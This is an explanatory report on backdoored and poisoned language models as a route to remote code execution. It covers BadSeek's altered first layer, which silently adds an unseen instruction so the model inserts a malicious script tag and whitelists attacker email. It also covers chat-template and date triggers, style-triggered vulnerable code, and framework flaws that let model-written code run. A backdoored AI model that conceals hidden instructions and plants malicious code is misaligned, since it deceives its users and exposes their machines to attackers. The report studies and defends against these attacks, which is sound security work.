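# Poisoned language models as a route to remote code execution

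## How a model file can carry an attack

A large language model is a set of numbers, learned from a large amount of text, that software uses to predict how a passage should continue. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. People mostly share these models through public hubs. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that one hub, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026.

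Anyone with an account can upload to such a hub, so a downloaded model may be poisoned, meaning that someone has altered its weights or accompanying files, directly or through the training data, to serve an attacker. The attacker may want remote code execution (RCE), which means making someone else's machine run commands the attacker chooses. Ordinary malware has to include a program to do this, but a poisoned model may not. Many applications now pass text to a language model and use the reply in their own operation (LLM-integrated applications). If such an application turns replies into commands, an attacker who shaped the replies can influence the commands.

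### What the download contains

People speak of "the model" as one thing, but a download is a bundle, and its parts carry different dangers.

| Part | What it does | Data or program |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine which text the model produces | Data, though some file formats leave room for a program beside the numbers |
| Settings | Give the size and layout of the network, which the loader needs to rebuild it | Data |
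| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model works on, and joins them up again | Mostly data (a vocabulary and rules) |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text format the model expects | Program; runs on every request |
| Python code (some models only) | Defines parts of the network that the standard library lacks | Program; runs when the model loads |

Older networks consisted of standard layers, which a settings file could describe in full. A settings file cannot describe a newer design that, for example, encodes the position of words in a novel way, so developers ship Python code that specifies how to apply the weights. Siddiq and colleagues, who analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs, explain that without it every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The loader (the library that reads a model's files and prepares the model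 to run) executes the code once the user switches on a setting that declares the source trustworthy. The code then has the same privileges as any other program the user starts.

Chat templates are less conspicuous. A model processes a conversation as one long run of text, with no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template adds markers that separate the system prompt (instructions the operator places before the user's text), the user's message and the model's earlier replies. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Writing a chat template*, developers write templates in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like code. A template loops over messages and branches on conditions, and it can exceed 100 lines for a model that uses tools. On Hugging Face, it normally sits in a separate file beside the tokenizer. GGUF, a format popular for local use, packs the weights, settings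 and template into a single file, where few people would think to look for a template. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that users generally treat the template as a formatting layer, although it is a program that helps determine the model's input.

### Three risks, and what self-hosting does about them

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) distinguishes three ways an untrusted model can harm the person using it. Early in 2025, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese startup, had set off an argument over whether it was safe to use. A common reassurance was that its weights are open, so users can run it on their own machines and keep their data there. Shankar thought this addressed too little of the risk.

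He called the most familiar risk "infrastructure". Whoever hosts a model receives everything users type into it and can do anything with that text. Self-hosting mostly removes this risk.

Shankar also discusses inference, by which he means the software needed to run the model. That code, or the file that stores the weights, may contain malware. Machine-learning researchers long used the Python format pickle, which can execute instructions while the loader unpacks the file, and Shankar says this has made such exploits fairly common. If anything, self-hosting creates this exposure, because someone who only chats with a hosted model never runs the loader.

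The embedded risk interested Shankar most. Even when the host and the code are trustworthy, the weights can make the model behave differently when certain words appear, because somebody tainted the training data or trained the model further for that purpose. Moving the model to another server does not remove this behaviour, because it is stored in the weights. Shankar observes that no method exists for "decompiling" the weights, so an analyst cannot take them apart like a suspicious program. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, says that the safetensors format mitigates attacks through pickle but does not address malicious behaviour by the model.

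The chat template doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is code that comes with the model, which would put it under inference. But the attack that Fogel and colleagues study uses only ordinary template features and works by changing the instructions the model receives, so a malware scanner has little to find, and the user sees what looks like embedded behaviour. Here it is more useful to distinguish attacks that bring their own program from attacks that work through what the model writes. The rest of this section is mainly about the second kind.

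### What "without running code" claims

A few terms first. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. (In older security usage the word means a secret way into a system. Here there need be no secret login, only a model that acts differently at certain moments.) The condition is the trigger, and what the attacker wants done once it appears is the payload. Write M for the clean model, M′ for the poisoned one, x for the input and P for the set of outputs that serve the attacker. A perfect backdoor would then satisfy:

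- M′(x) ≈ M(x) when x lacks the trigger
- M′(x) is in P when x contains it

The upper line is why a poisoned model can pass ordinary testing. The lower line gives the attack success rate, the usual measure of an attack, which is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish concrete triggers, such as a particular inserted word, from what they call meta-triggers, which are properties of the input, such as a certain sentence structure. They draw the same distinction for payloads, since an attacker may want one exact word in the output or any output that fits a description. They also include attacks in which nobody modifies the input and the model misbehaves on some class of natural requests.

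That last possibility is important for an offline attack, in which the file contains everything needed and the attacker need not reach the victim's machine to start it. The attacker cannot type the trigger, so it has to appear without their help. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary that a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the model's performance suffers and users grow suspicious. A phrase rare enough to stay hidden may never occur. A date avoids this problem because it is absent from every test that people run beforehand and present in every request from then on. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used a calendar year as the trigger for its experimental agents.

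Shankar built BadSeek, a coding model that slips hidden code into the web pages it writes. He described the accompanying software as potentially allowing "offline remote code execution without running any actual code on the victim's machine", the phrase that made this subject notorious. RepositoryStats' *sshh12 / llm_backdoor* (2025) reproduces his description. Read literally, the phrase contradicts itself, because remote code execution means that code runs.

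A model file can arguably carry an attack even when the attacker supplies no program. The file contains numbers and perhaps a template, and the victim's own trusted application executes what the model writes. An agent, for example, is an application that lets a model make tool calls in a loop until a task is done. A tool call is structured model output that the application treats as a request to do something, such as run a command. If a poisoned model adds a malicious request to the legitimate ones, the application may carry it out in the same way, with the user's permissions. According to NIST, a common feature of these systems is that applications may use model output to construct a command and then execute it without human supervision.

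The word "potentially" in Shankar's description matters because whether a command runs depends on the program connected to the model. If the same poisoned model is connected to a program that only displays text, no command runs. The victim might still copy bad code from the screen and run it, but that route is slower and depends on the victim's choice.

### Who might alter a model

An attacker who publishes the model has the most power. In the threat model of Pallakonda and colleagues, the attacker trains and releases the model, and so controls the data, the training procedure and the training objective. The attacker has no control over the victim's deployment, prompts or monitoring. The victim chooses the model based on benchmark scores and treats it as a black box.

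An attacker who redistributes an existing model needs much less. Original developers tend to release weights at full precision, and volunteers then compress them into smaller files that people run at home or on modest servers. Fogel and colleagues consider an attacker at this redistribution stage, who takes a legitimate GGUF file, replaces the template and uploads the result without training anything or changing the weights. Siddiq and colleagues describe similar scenarios for models with bundled Python code. An attacker can publish a malicious copy as an improved version, hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or tamper with the files before they reach the user, for example on a mirror site or in a local cache.

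An attacker can also taint the training data and leave an honest developer to train the model with their own procedure and publish it. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning, and they reserve "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. In data poisoning, the developer is the first victim, and the attacker can at best guess how the developer will train. Getting the data in may be the easier part. Developers scrape huge amounts of text from the open web, and NIST describes how a dataset can consist of a list of web addresses, some of whose domains an attacker can buy and fill with new content.

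A digital signature or checksum can show that a file is the one its publisher released. If the user checks it against the original publisher's record, it can reveal that a redistributor changed the file or that the download was tampered with. It does not help when the publisher is malicious, because the signature is genuine, or when an honest publisher trained the model on tainted data. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes adoption as limited and finds no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms.

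Adapting a model to an organisation's own needs may not remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training.

### How prompt injection differs

A model can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with it. Prompt injection requires an attacker to get malicious text to the model while it is running, either directly or by changing a document that the application will fetch. For example, an agent might open a web page containing instructions that the model follows as though its user had given them. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so a model can treat text it should only process as an instruction.

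Prompt injection and a poisoned model file can both make an application run a command that its user never wanted, but defences that filter input against the first do not carry over to the second. An injected instruction is in the incoming text, where a filter has at least a chance of finding it. With a backdoor in the weights, the incoming text may be an innocent request on an ordinary date. With an altered template, the hostile instruction comes from inside the model's own package, along a path that input filters do not cover. According to a comparison by Fogel and colleagues, poisoned weights and altered templates also persist after the model is reloaded, whereas a prompt injection does not.

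Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts 116 papers by the component under attack and by the time over which the attack unfolds, and puts payloads that sit in weights or training data into a time class separate from ordinary injection. For attacks of that class on the tool-execution layer, which is close to the situation described here, Chu found no published defence up to April 2026. (One person did all the sorting, and the survey counts only 18 papers on defences, so the gap may be partly a matter of where Chu looked. Pallakonda and colleagues have tested defences since.)

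Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is true of an input filter when the model is poisoned, but checks on tool calls can still help. Even if the backdoor is in the weights, an agent's harmful request has to pass through the tool layer before anything happens, and a check there can catch it regardless of where the request came from.

### The conditions that must all hold

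A poisoned file on a hub harms nobody by being there. For an offline attack to end in damage, all of the following must happen:

1. Someone adopts the model. Benchmark scores and high download counts encourage this, and Fogel and colleagues note that people treat download counts as an informal sign of safety.
2. The trigger occurs in the course of the victim's own use.
3. The model complies and produces the output that the attacker wanted.
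4. The application acts on that output unchecked, or a person approves it without noticing.
5. The effect gets out. For stolen passwords, this means that the network lets the data leave.

The last condition depends on the payload. An attacker needs an outside connection to steal something, but not to destroy something. Shankar imagines a backdoored model sabotaging a facility whose computers have no link to the internet. To meet the condition there, the command only has to reach the equipment.

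Since each condition presupposes the ones above it, the probabilities multiply. For people who have already adopted the model, adoption is certain and drops out:

P(harm | adopted) = P(trigger) × P(model complies | trigger) × P(application acts | output) × P(effect gets out | action)

Suppose that the trigger occurs at some point for 10% of adopters, that the model then complies for 99.6% of them, that half of the applications act on the output unchecked, and that the effect is not contained in 40% of those cases. The attack would then harm 0.1 × 0.996 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0199, or about 2% of adopters, which is about 199 out of 10,000. The 99.6% is the lowest success rate that Pallakonda and colleagues report for their poisoned agents. The other three figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

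In this example, the total of 199 people depends almost entirely on factors other than the model's obedience. Raising obedience from 99.6% to 100% would add roughly one person, while halving the share of applications that act unchecked would spare about 100. If the attacker used a trigger date that every adopter eventually reaches, the trigger probability would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the total to nearly 2,000.

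Multiplying in this way treats each factor as a share of people, which leaves out the effect of repeated use. If an application asks its user to approve each command, and the user judges each one independently with an even chance of approving it, then ten triggered requests would get at least one bad command approved with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Real users are probably more consistent, with some reading every command and others reading none, but they may also drift from one habit to the other. Pallakonda and colleagues give a plausible but unmeasured account of this drift, in which a user reviews every call at first, sees correct results for a while, then switches to automatic approval and reads only the agent's summary.

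Experiments usually measure only whether the model complies. Researchers supply the trigger themselves, so the second condition is always met, and then count outputs. The success rate in *SilentCall* is the fraction of triggered conversations in which the model emits the malicious call, whether or not any application would have executed it. Such figures suggest that someone can build a dependable backdoor of this kind, but they do not measure the probability that a person who downloads a poisoned model will come to harm. Some studies go further. Fogel and colleagues also ran altered models inside working agent software, which tests whether those particular applications act and whether the effect gets out. Laboratory trials of a model cannot show how many users run similar set-ups, with similar permissions and similarly little supervision.

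A defender can use the same arithmetic without knowing most of the numbers. NIST advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications to limit the harm that attacker-controlled output can do. This addresses the two conditions the victim controls, which are whether the application acts on the model's output and whether the attack has a way out. It helps no matter how reliably the trigger works.

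## BadSeek: a coding model altered to insert hidden code

Shrivu Shankar built BadSeek over a weekend and published it in February 2025. He started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model of about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and altered it to insert hidden code into some of its output. The name plays on DeepSeek, whose R1 model had started the debate about self-hosting. Shankar did not use a DeepSeek model, and he says he doesn't know whether DeepSeek's models contain backdoors.

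*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports that the alteration took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Shankar changed only the model's first layer, which explains much of what BadSeek could and couldn't do.

### An instruction that nobody typed

Most of a model like Qwen is a stack of decoder layers. For each piece of text, a layer receives a long list of numbers called the hidden state, updates it using the text that came before, and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the software turns the hidden state into a prediction of the next word. The hidden states carry information about the conversation, including what the system prompt asked for, but a person looking at them sees only numbers.

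Shankar compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a phrase along a line and each passes on what they think they heard. BadSeek's altered layer is like a first player who reliably mishears. It receives an ordinary system prompt, such as one asking for help with web pages, and passes on roughly the hidden state that would have resulted if the attacker had added an instruction to that prompt. The instruction never appears in the conversation, so the user can't see it.

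In symbols, write h(s) for the hidden state that Qwen's original first layer produces from a system prompt s, and s⁺ for a version of the same prompt that contains the attacker's instruction. The altered first layer h′ then satisfies

h′(s) ≈ h(s⁺)

Shankar left the later layers unchanged. They process this hidden state as they would in Qwen, so BadSeek's reply to s is much like Qwen's reply to s⁺.

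This probably explains why so little training was enough. Qwen could already write web pages and follow a system prompt, so Shankar only had to swap one instruction for another and needed no examples of malicious code. The same reasoning suggests that a hidden instruction should fail in BadSeek if Qwen would refuse it or carry it out badly when given it openly in a system prompt.

Shankar also required BadSeek to have the same number of parameters as the original and to run on the same code, so the download contains no extra component that might make someone suspicious.

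### What it did, and how often

When BadSeek wrote a web page, it added a script tag that would make a browser fetch and run a program from a domain Shankar owned. When he used the model as an email filter, it classified messages from that domain as safe, even if they were malicious. He intended it to behave just like Qwen on other requests.

He called the backdoor reliable and showed examples, but published no success rate. *Backdoored Model*, the Hugging Face page for the weights, labels the model as backdoored and lists some trial prompts but no scores.

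The only outside evidence comes from people who tried the demo. *Show HN* (sshh12, 2025) is Shankar's announcement, posted under his username on the programmers' forum Hacker News. A user called computator copied the system prompt from the blog post, including its typo, and asked for a page where people enter their bank details. The result did not contain the domain. computator wrote of running the model locally, but gave the address of Shankar's hosted demo. Another user, nirui, asked for a login form in two slightly different ways and got the tag both times.

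Two successes in three attempts give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. Even if the attempts were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%.

nirui noticed something more useful. In one reply, the model remarked that it had included the tag "as per your requirement", although nirui had required nothing of the sort. This is what one would expect from the mechanism. The later layers received a hidden state resembling one with such an instruction in it, and the model then described the instruction as if the user had given it. nirui found the remark suspicious, but thought a better system prompt could get rid of it. Another user replied that plenty of programmers would click "Apply" without reading that far.

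### Was it remote code execution?

According to the project description on RepositoryStats, the tools could "thwart LLM-based fraud/moderation systems" as well as enable "offline remote code execution". The email example supports the claim about fraud systems, at least on a small scale, since a filter that lets an attacker's messages through has failed even if no code runs.

The web-page example is far from remote code execution. BadSeek wrote text but ran no command on a victim's machine. Somebody then had to save the page and open it, or publish it for others to open. The script would run inside a browser, which normally keeps a page's scripts away from the rest of the computer. It could read a password typed into the page, which would be serious on a bank's login form, but it could not ordinarily delete files or start other programs.

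The term "offline" also overstates how self-contained the attack is. The backdoor activates without any contact from the attacker, but the tag it inserts only points to a program on a server. The attacker has to keep that server running, and the victim's browser has to be able to reach it.

The claim is more plausible when other software acts on what the model writes. On Hacker News, the user hansvm pointed out that some editor extensions run a project's tests automatically, so malicious code could take over a developer's machine before the developer read it. sshh12 agreed and mentioned a mode of the code editor Cursor that writes code and runs commands by itself. The BadSeek demonstration didn't include any software of this kind.

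A user called fny thought the worry was misplaced because third-party packages (ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own) carry a "far, far greater" risk. The user argued that someone who copies code out of a chat has to look at it at least briefly, whereas hardly anyone reads an entire package. That seems right for a programmer who does look, but the two risks can combine. Shankar's example of a subtler payload is a one-character typo that the model inserts in a package name, causing a malicious package to be installed.

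### Four ways to catch it

Shankar considered four defences and thought none of them very reliable. His objections are better against some than against others.

Someone who has the original Qwen can compare its weights with BadSeek's. Shankar plotted the difference between a normal and a backdoored model to show that nobody can tell from it what the changes are for. An attacker could also claim the changes were a small improvement, or rounding errors from compressing the model. If the developer published only the backdoored version, there is no original to compare it with.

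This last objection is the hardest to answer, unless a scanner can recognise backdoored weights without a clean copy. When someone openly presents a model as an improved version of Qwen, users expect the weights to differ and learn nothing from finding that they do. The other objections matter less to someone deciding whether to use a file. If the uploader claims to offer an exact copy, any difference is enough reason to reject it. Compression normally alters weights throughout the network, so it is an unlikely explanation for changes confined to one layer.

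Code review looks more promising, since BadSeek's script tag is visible in the page's code. Shankar replies that the code may do damage before review, when a developer runs it on their own machine, and that a real attacker would choose something harder to spot than a foreign web address. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to run new code in an isolated environment and to have software check it as well as people. Review can still help, though, and nirui caught the tag by reading the output.

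One could also send the model a huge number of prompts and search the replies for anything malicious. If the backdoor shows itself on a share f of the test prompts, then n independent prompts reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one in a thousand test prompts triggers the backdoor, running a thousand gives a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Shankar objects that an attacker can tie the backdoor to one particular system prompt, in which case no number of tests without that prompt will help. But the organisation deploying the model knows its own system prompt and can use it in every test, so testing is a much stronger defence for that organisation than for the public at large.

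Shankar adds that testers may be unable to tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary mistake by the model. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to deploy the model, because an exploitable mistake is also a reason to keep it out of production.

Finally, a user can ask the model for its instructions and compare the answer with the real system prompt. This works on BadSeek, probably for the same reason that its reply to nirui mentioned a "requirement". Shankar thinks an attacker could easily train the model not to reveal its hidden instructions, and he is likely right, though he doesn't report doing it. The check is easy to run, and an answer that mentions an unknown instruction is a strong warning, but an answer that matches the system prompt doesn't show that the model is safe.

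### Thompson's compiler

Schneier (2025) shared the project with his readers in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, calling it "Scary research". It reminded one of them, and several people on Hacker News, of a lecture from four decades earlier.

Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code that computers run. He altered a C compiler so that whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this alteration. But the compiler also translated its own source code, so Thompson added a second alteration that recognised that code and put both alterations back in. After translating this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source, and the corrupt compiler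 would still turn the clean source into another corrupt compiler.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, adds that Thompson tried the attack on an experimental victim, who never noticed. Even inspecting the machine code did not help, because the compiler had also altered the tool used to inspect it.

BadSeek resembles an attack on a compiler. Both corrupt a tool that produces code, and in both cases the text that people normally check (the compiler's source, or the system prompt) looks harmless. A reader of Schneier's blog objected to calling such models "open source", since weights are more like machine code than source code.

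In some ways Thompson's attack is worse. His backdoor appeared only in machine code, which few people read, while BadSeek puts its payload in the web page it gives the user. His compiler also infected its successors, which BadSeek doesn't do, and users can get rid of Shankar's change by going back to Alibaba's original Qwen.

A backdoored compiler has a better remedy than a backdoored model. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test for Thompson's attack. In the simplest case, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the source code accurately describes what the suspect compiler does. The defender chooses the second compiler, which can have flaws as long as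 it has no backdoor that affects this test.

The test requires source code and a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. In practice, model weights have no equivalent of either. The closest thing to their source code is the training data and procedure, which most developers don't publish. A Hacker News user, a2128, noted that repeating the training of a large model could cost millions, and that differences in hardware and software would probably prevent an exact match anyway.

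Even an exact match would prove less about a model than about a compiler. Wheeler points out that a compiler that passes his test may still be harmful, but people can review its source code instead of its machine code. Programmers do that kind of review every day, but nobody can review terabytes of training text in the same way, and a reviewer who tried might not recognise the poisoned part.

### Later measurements on code models

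BadSeek didn't show how often such a backdoor works or whether it can produce something less conspicuous than a foreign script tag. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested both on models that complete a function inside a programmer's file. An attacker can't type a trigger into that file, so the researchers used its formatting style as the trigger, which the victim's own tools can supply. Many projects run a program that arranges spaces and line breaks according to fixed rules, and 68% of the leading Python projects the researchers examined enforce such a style.

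The payload was an ordinary-looking security flaw. The main experiments used five copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model behind BadSeek, each poisoned with a different class of flaw. For real Python files, the table gives the percentage of completions that contained the flaw. "Related" files involve tasks where the flaw could easily arise, and "random" files are a general sample of 1,000.

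| Flaw | Related, trigger | Related, no trigger | Random, trigger | Random, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 90.9 | 5.8 | 46.8 | 1.4 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8 | 5.4 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| Letting input run system commands | 80.9 | 3.6 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Letting input run scripts in a web page | 95.2 | 9.5 | 83.2 | 0.6 |
| Letting input alter a database query | 35.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

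The paper's discussion highlights a result in which the poisoned model produced the flaw in 90.9% of cases with the trigger and 5.8% without it. The unpoisoned model produced the same flaw in 3.4% of cases, so the poisoned copy was only slightly worse when the trigger was absent. On random files the attack succeeded about half as often, perhaps because many of them have no natural place for the mistake. The database flaw hardly appeared in those files. Tran and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training made this type of flaw harder to plant.

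The row on system commands is the most relevant to remote code execution. If a programmer publishes a service with that flaw, an outsider can send it crafted input and run commands on the server. The attacker still has to find and exploit the service, so this is not an offline attack either, but the result is more serious than anything BadSeek demonstrated.

Poisoning made these models worse at ordinary programming. According to the abstract, scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5%, but the paper's detailed results include larger drops. The copy poisoned to skip input checks fell from 85.4% to 80.0% of problems solved at the first attempt on one test and from 90.5% to 83.6% on the other. A user who compared these scores with the original model's might notice the drop, but would probably blame poor training.

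Telling the model to write secure code made practically no difference. Checking the code afterwards should do better than the paper's emphasis on stealth suggests. Tran and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable when CodeQL, a widely used program for finding security flaws, reported it. By construction, then, a developer who ran the same CodeQL checks would get a warning about every success in the table. (They did test another checking tool, CodeShield, and report that the attack withstands it. Flaws that CodeQL misses don't appear in the figures at all.)

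In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports training five open-weight models to repair faulty code and to add a harmless marker line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All five added the marker in all 613 kernel cases and in none of the 328 others, while still repairing the code correctly. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. Mada works for a security company that sells a related product.

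Zero leaks out of 328 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.9%. Of the 613 kernel cases, 463 involved files that the models had not seen in training, but there were only four such files. The two examples that Mada prints look like short functions written for the test and labelled with real kernel file names, so the models may have learned to recognise the names more than the code.

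Shankar also predicted that a "BadSeek R1", a reasoning model that displays innocent-looking reasoning and then writes malicious code, would be nearly as easy to make. *AKRASIA* (2026) studies backdoors in reasoning models for code. Tran and colleagues also poisoned a model derived from DeepSeek R1, and flaws were on average 62.4 percentage points more common with the trigger than without it. They scored only the finished code, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would have revealed the attack.

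The evidence on removing such backdoors is mixed. Tran and colleagues trained a smaller poisoned model further on 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger present, the rate at which it wrote code with unchecked input barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.8%, while the rate for the database flaw fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on harmless data effectively disabled backdoors in Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters.

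The payloads may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues wanted exact output, such as an encryption key known to the attacker, and one wrong character ruins a key. If each character of a 64-character key independently had a 99% chance of surviving further training, the whole key would survive only 53% of the time. A function can omit a security check in many ways, so small changes to the model matter less. BadSeek's payload is in between, since the web address has to be exact but is short. Shankar did not report whether it survives further training.

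## Applications that execute what a model writes

BadSeek only wrote code, which someone else had to run. Many applications run the model's code themselves, usually because their users want an answer that a language model can't reliably give in prose. A model asked to add up ten thousand sales figures will probably get the sum wrong, but it can write a short program to calculate it correctly. If the application runs the program and shows the result, the user doesn't need to know any programming.

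Developers usually build such applications with a framework, such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, which supplies the instructions to the model, the code that handles its replies and the connections to other software. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched eleven frameworks for flaws and then attacked applications of the kind people build with them.

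### One harmless question

Suppose that someone uploads a table to a data-analysis website and asks how many items it contains. Liu and colleagues draw the path of such a question through an application. With the parser and the operating system added, it looks like this:

1. The user types the question into a web page.
2. The page sends it to the framework on the application's server.
3. The framework inserts the question into a longer prompt, which describes the table and asks for Python code, and sends this prompt to the model.
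4. The model returns text containing, say, one line of Python that counts the rows.
5. A parser in the framework separates the code from any words around it.
6. The framework passes the code to a Python interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions. If the code needs a file or a network connection, the interpreter requests it from the operating system.
7. The framework collects the result, and the page displays it.

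The model's output is only text until an interpreter runs it in step 6. Before then, even a line that would delete every file on the server is harmless. The model can't delete files itself, but the interpreter runs under the application's account and can delete any file that account is allowed to delete. The operating system checks the account's permissions but can't check why the model wrote the line. The user sees only a question and an answer, and may not know that a program ran.

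### Four routes from text to action

Running generated code is one of several ways in which a model's output can have effects.

| Route | What the model writes | What acts on it | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The name of a function and its arguments | The agent's software, which calls the function | The account that runs the agent |
| Code the application runs | A program | An interpreter | The account that runs the interpreter |
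| Code a person installs | A program | A programmer who runs or publishes it | The programmer's, then those of anyone who runs the finished software |
| Decision | A label or score, such as "safe" | Another system that follows it | That system's |

Microsoft (2026) illustrates tool calls with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model writes the name of a search function and the argument "Paris", and the agent's software calls the function. The model can choose only among the functions the developer has offered, but this may not be much safer than letting it write any program, because some tools accept operating system commands and others insert an argument, even one as ordinary as a city name, into a program.

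BadSeek's web pages are an example of the third route, and its email filter is an example of the fourth. In the fourth, the model's decision doesn't execute anything by itself, but it can let malicious content through.

The first two routes fit remote code execution most closely, because a command can run within seconds without anyone reading it.

### How Liu and colleagues found the flaws

Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool that searches a framework's source code for chains of function calls that lead from the functions application developers use directly to functions that execute text as code. It found 51 such chains in the eleven frameworks, and 44 of them proved able to run arbitrary code. The chains were short, averaging two to six calls depending on the framework, which the researchers take as a sign that the flaws were simple.

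Several chains can lead to the same flaw. The final count was 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17. Thirteen received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and six of those had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The abstract gives the total as 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, but the paper's table lists them all in ten. The remaining framework, AutoGPT, ran the model's code inside a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

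Three of the 20 flaws don't depend on the model. An attacker can exploit them by sending a request directly to the application or getting it to load a malicious file. In the other 17, the application executes something the model wrote. Going by the paper's descriptions, the application ran the model's code without any check in 11 of these cases, and a sandbox or an earlier fix failed in the other 6.

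A flaw in a framework does harm only if someone builds on it, so Liu and colleagues also looked for live applications. They searched GitHub for projects that used any of six vulnerable functions and found 453, but only 24 working public applications. They then used keywords from those applications' descriptions to find 27 more in app markets, where the source code is usually closed. They attacked these 51 applications with hostile prompts.

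| Outcome | Open source code (24) | Closed source code (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the attacker's code | 13 | 3 |
| Ran the attacker's database commands | 1 | 0 |
| Failed with errors during testing | 7 | 6 |
| Could not execute code | 1 | 9 |
| Restricted what users could ask | 1 | 2 |
| Protected the execution of code | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 |

The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, or a third. That share can't be generalized to all AI applications, because the researchers looked for ones likely to run model-written code. But the sample also included 23 applications that either broke down or couldn't run code. The attacks succeeded on 61% of the other 28.

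Liu and colleagues attribute the much higher rate among open applications to attackers being able to read the code. Part of the gap exists because many of the closed applications never ran code. With those and the broken applications excluded, the attacks still worked on 14 of 16 open applications and only 3 of 12 closed ones.

Fourteen of the successful attacks gave lasting control of the server, and four gave full administrator rights. An attacker with that much control can also harm the application's other users. Liu and colleagues altered a copy of an application installed on their own machine so that it kept working normally while passing on the access keys its users typed in.

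Developers of eight frameworks replied to the reports within about two days, but repairs often took a long time. Some application developers had protections in place within two hours, while seven of the reports to application developers had received no reply. The researchers found a way around one repair to LlamaIndex. LangChain and LlamaIndex now warn developers about the functions that execute code. The warning helps those who read it, but the functions remain in use.

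### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

The study covers software from 2023 and 2024, and developers have repaired many of the flaws since. The same kinds of flaw keep returning.

Liu and colleagues' list included a component of Langroid, one of the eleven frameworks, that answers questions about tables. In May 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, recorded that this component evaluated untrusted input as code and that version 0.53.15 filtered the input. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25481*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attackers could bypass that filter until version 0.59.32. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), published in July 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10, describes the earlier protection as incomplete and lists 0.65.2 as the first safe version.

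The hotel search in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, failed in much the same way. The framework's default search inserted the city name from the model's tool call into a line of Python and executed the line, so a city name that contained code could run as code. The developers had foreseen this and written a blocklist of dangerous terms for the software to reject. They had also removed Python's usual built-in functions from the environment in which the line ran, but Microsoft's researchers got past both defenses.

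*MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes another blocklist that attackers can evade, in a tool that passes commands directly to the operating system. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified the vendor in January 2026 and published in March without obtaining a statement or a patch.

Blocklists often fail because a programming language offers many ways to express the same operation, and the developer has to think of all of them. With an allowlist, the developer permits only the operations the application needs and rejects everything else. A hotel search, for example, needs to do little more than compare a value with a city name. Microsoft's fix for Semantic Kernel relies mainly on allowlists, and CERT/CC recommends them for MS-Agent.

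A second flaw in Semantic Kernel arose because a developer accidentally marked a helper function as a tool, which let the model call it. The framework could run generated code in an isolated cloud environment, and the helper copied files from there to the machine running the agent. The model could choose where to save the file, including places from which Windows would later run it. The attack therefore needed one tool call to create a file in the isolated environment and another to copy it out, and the agent was allowed to make both. Chu argues that this is typical of agents, whose authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action looks like an attack. Microsoft removed the marking and restricted where the helper can save files.

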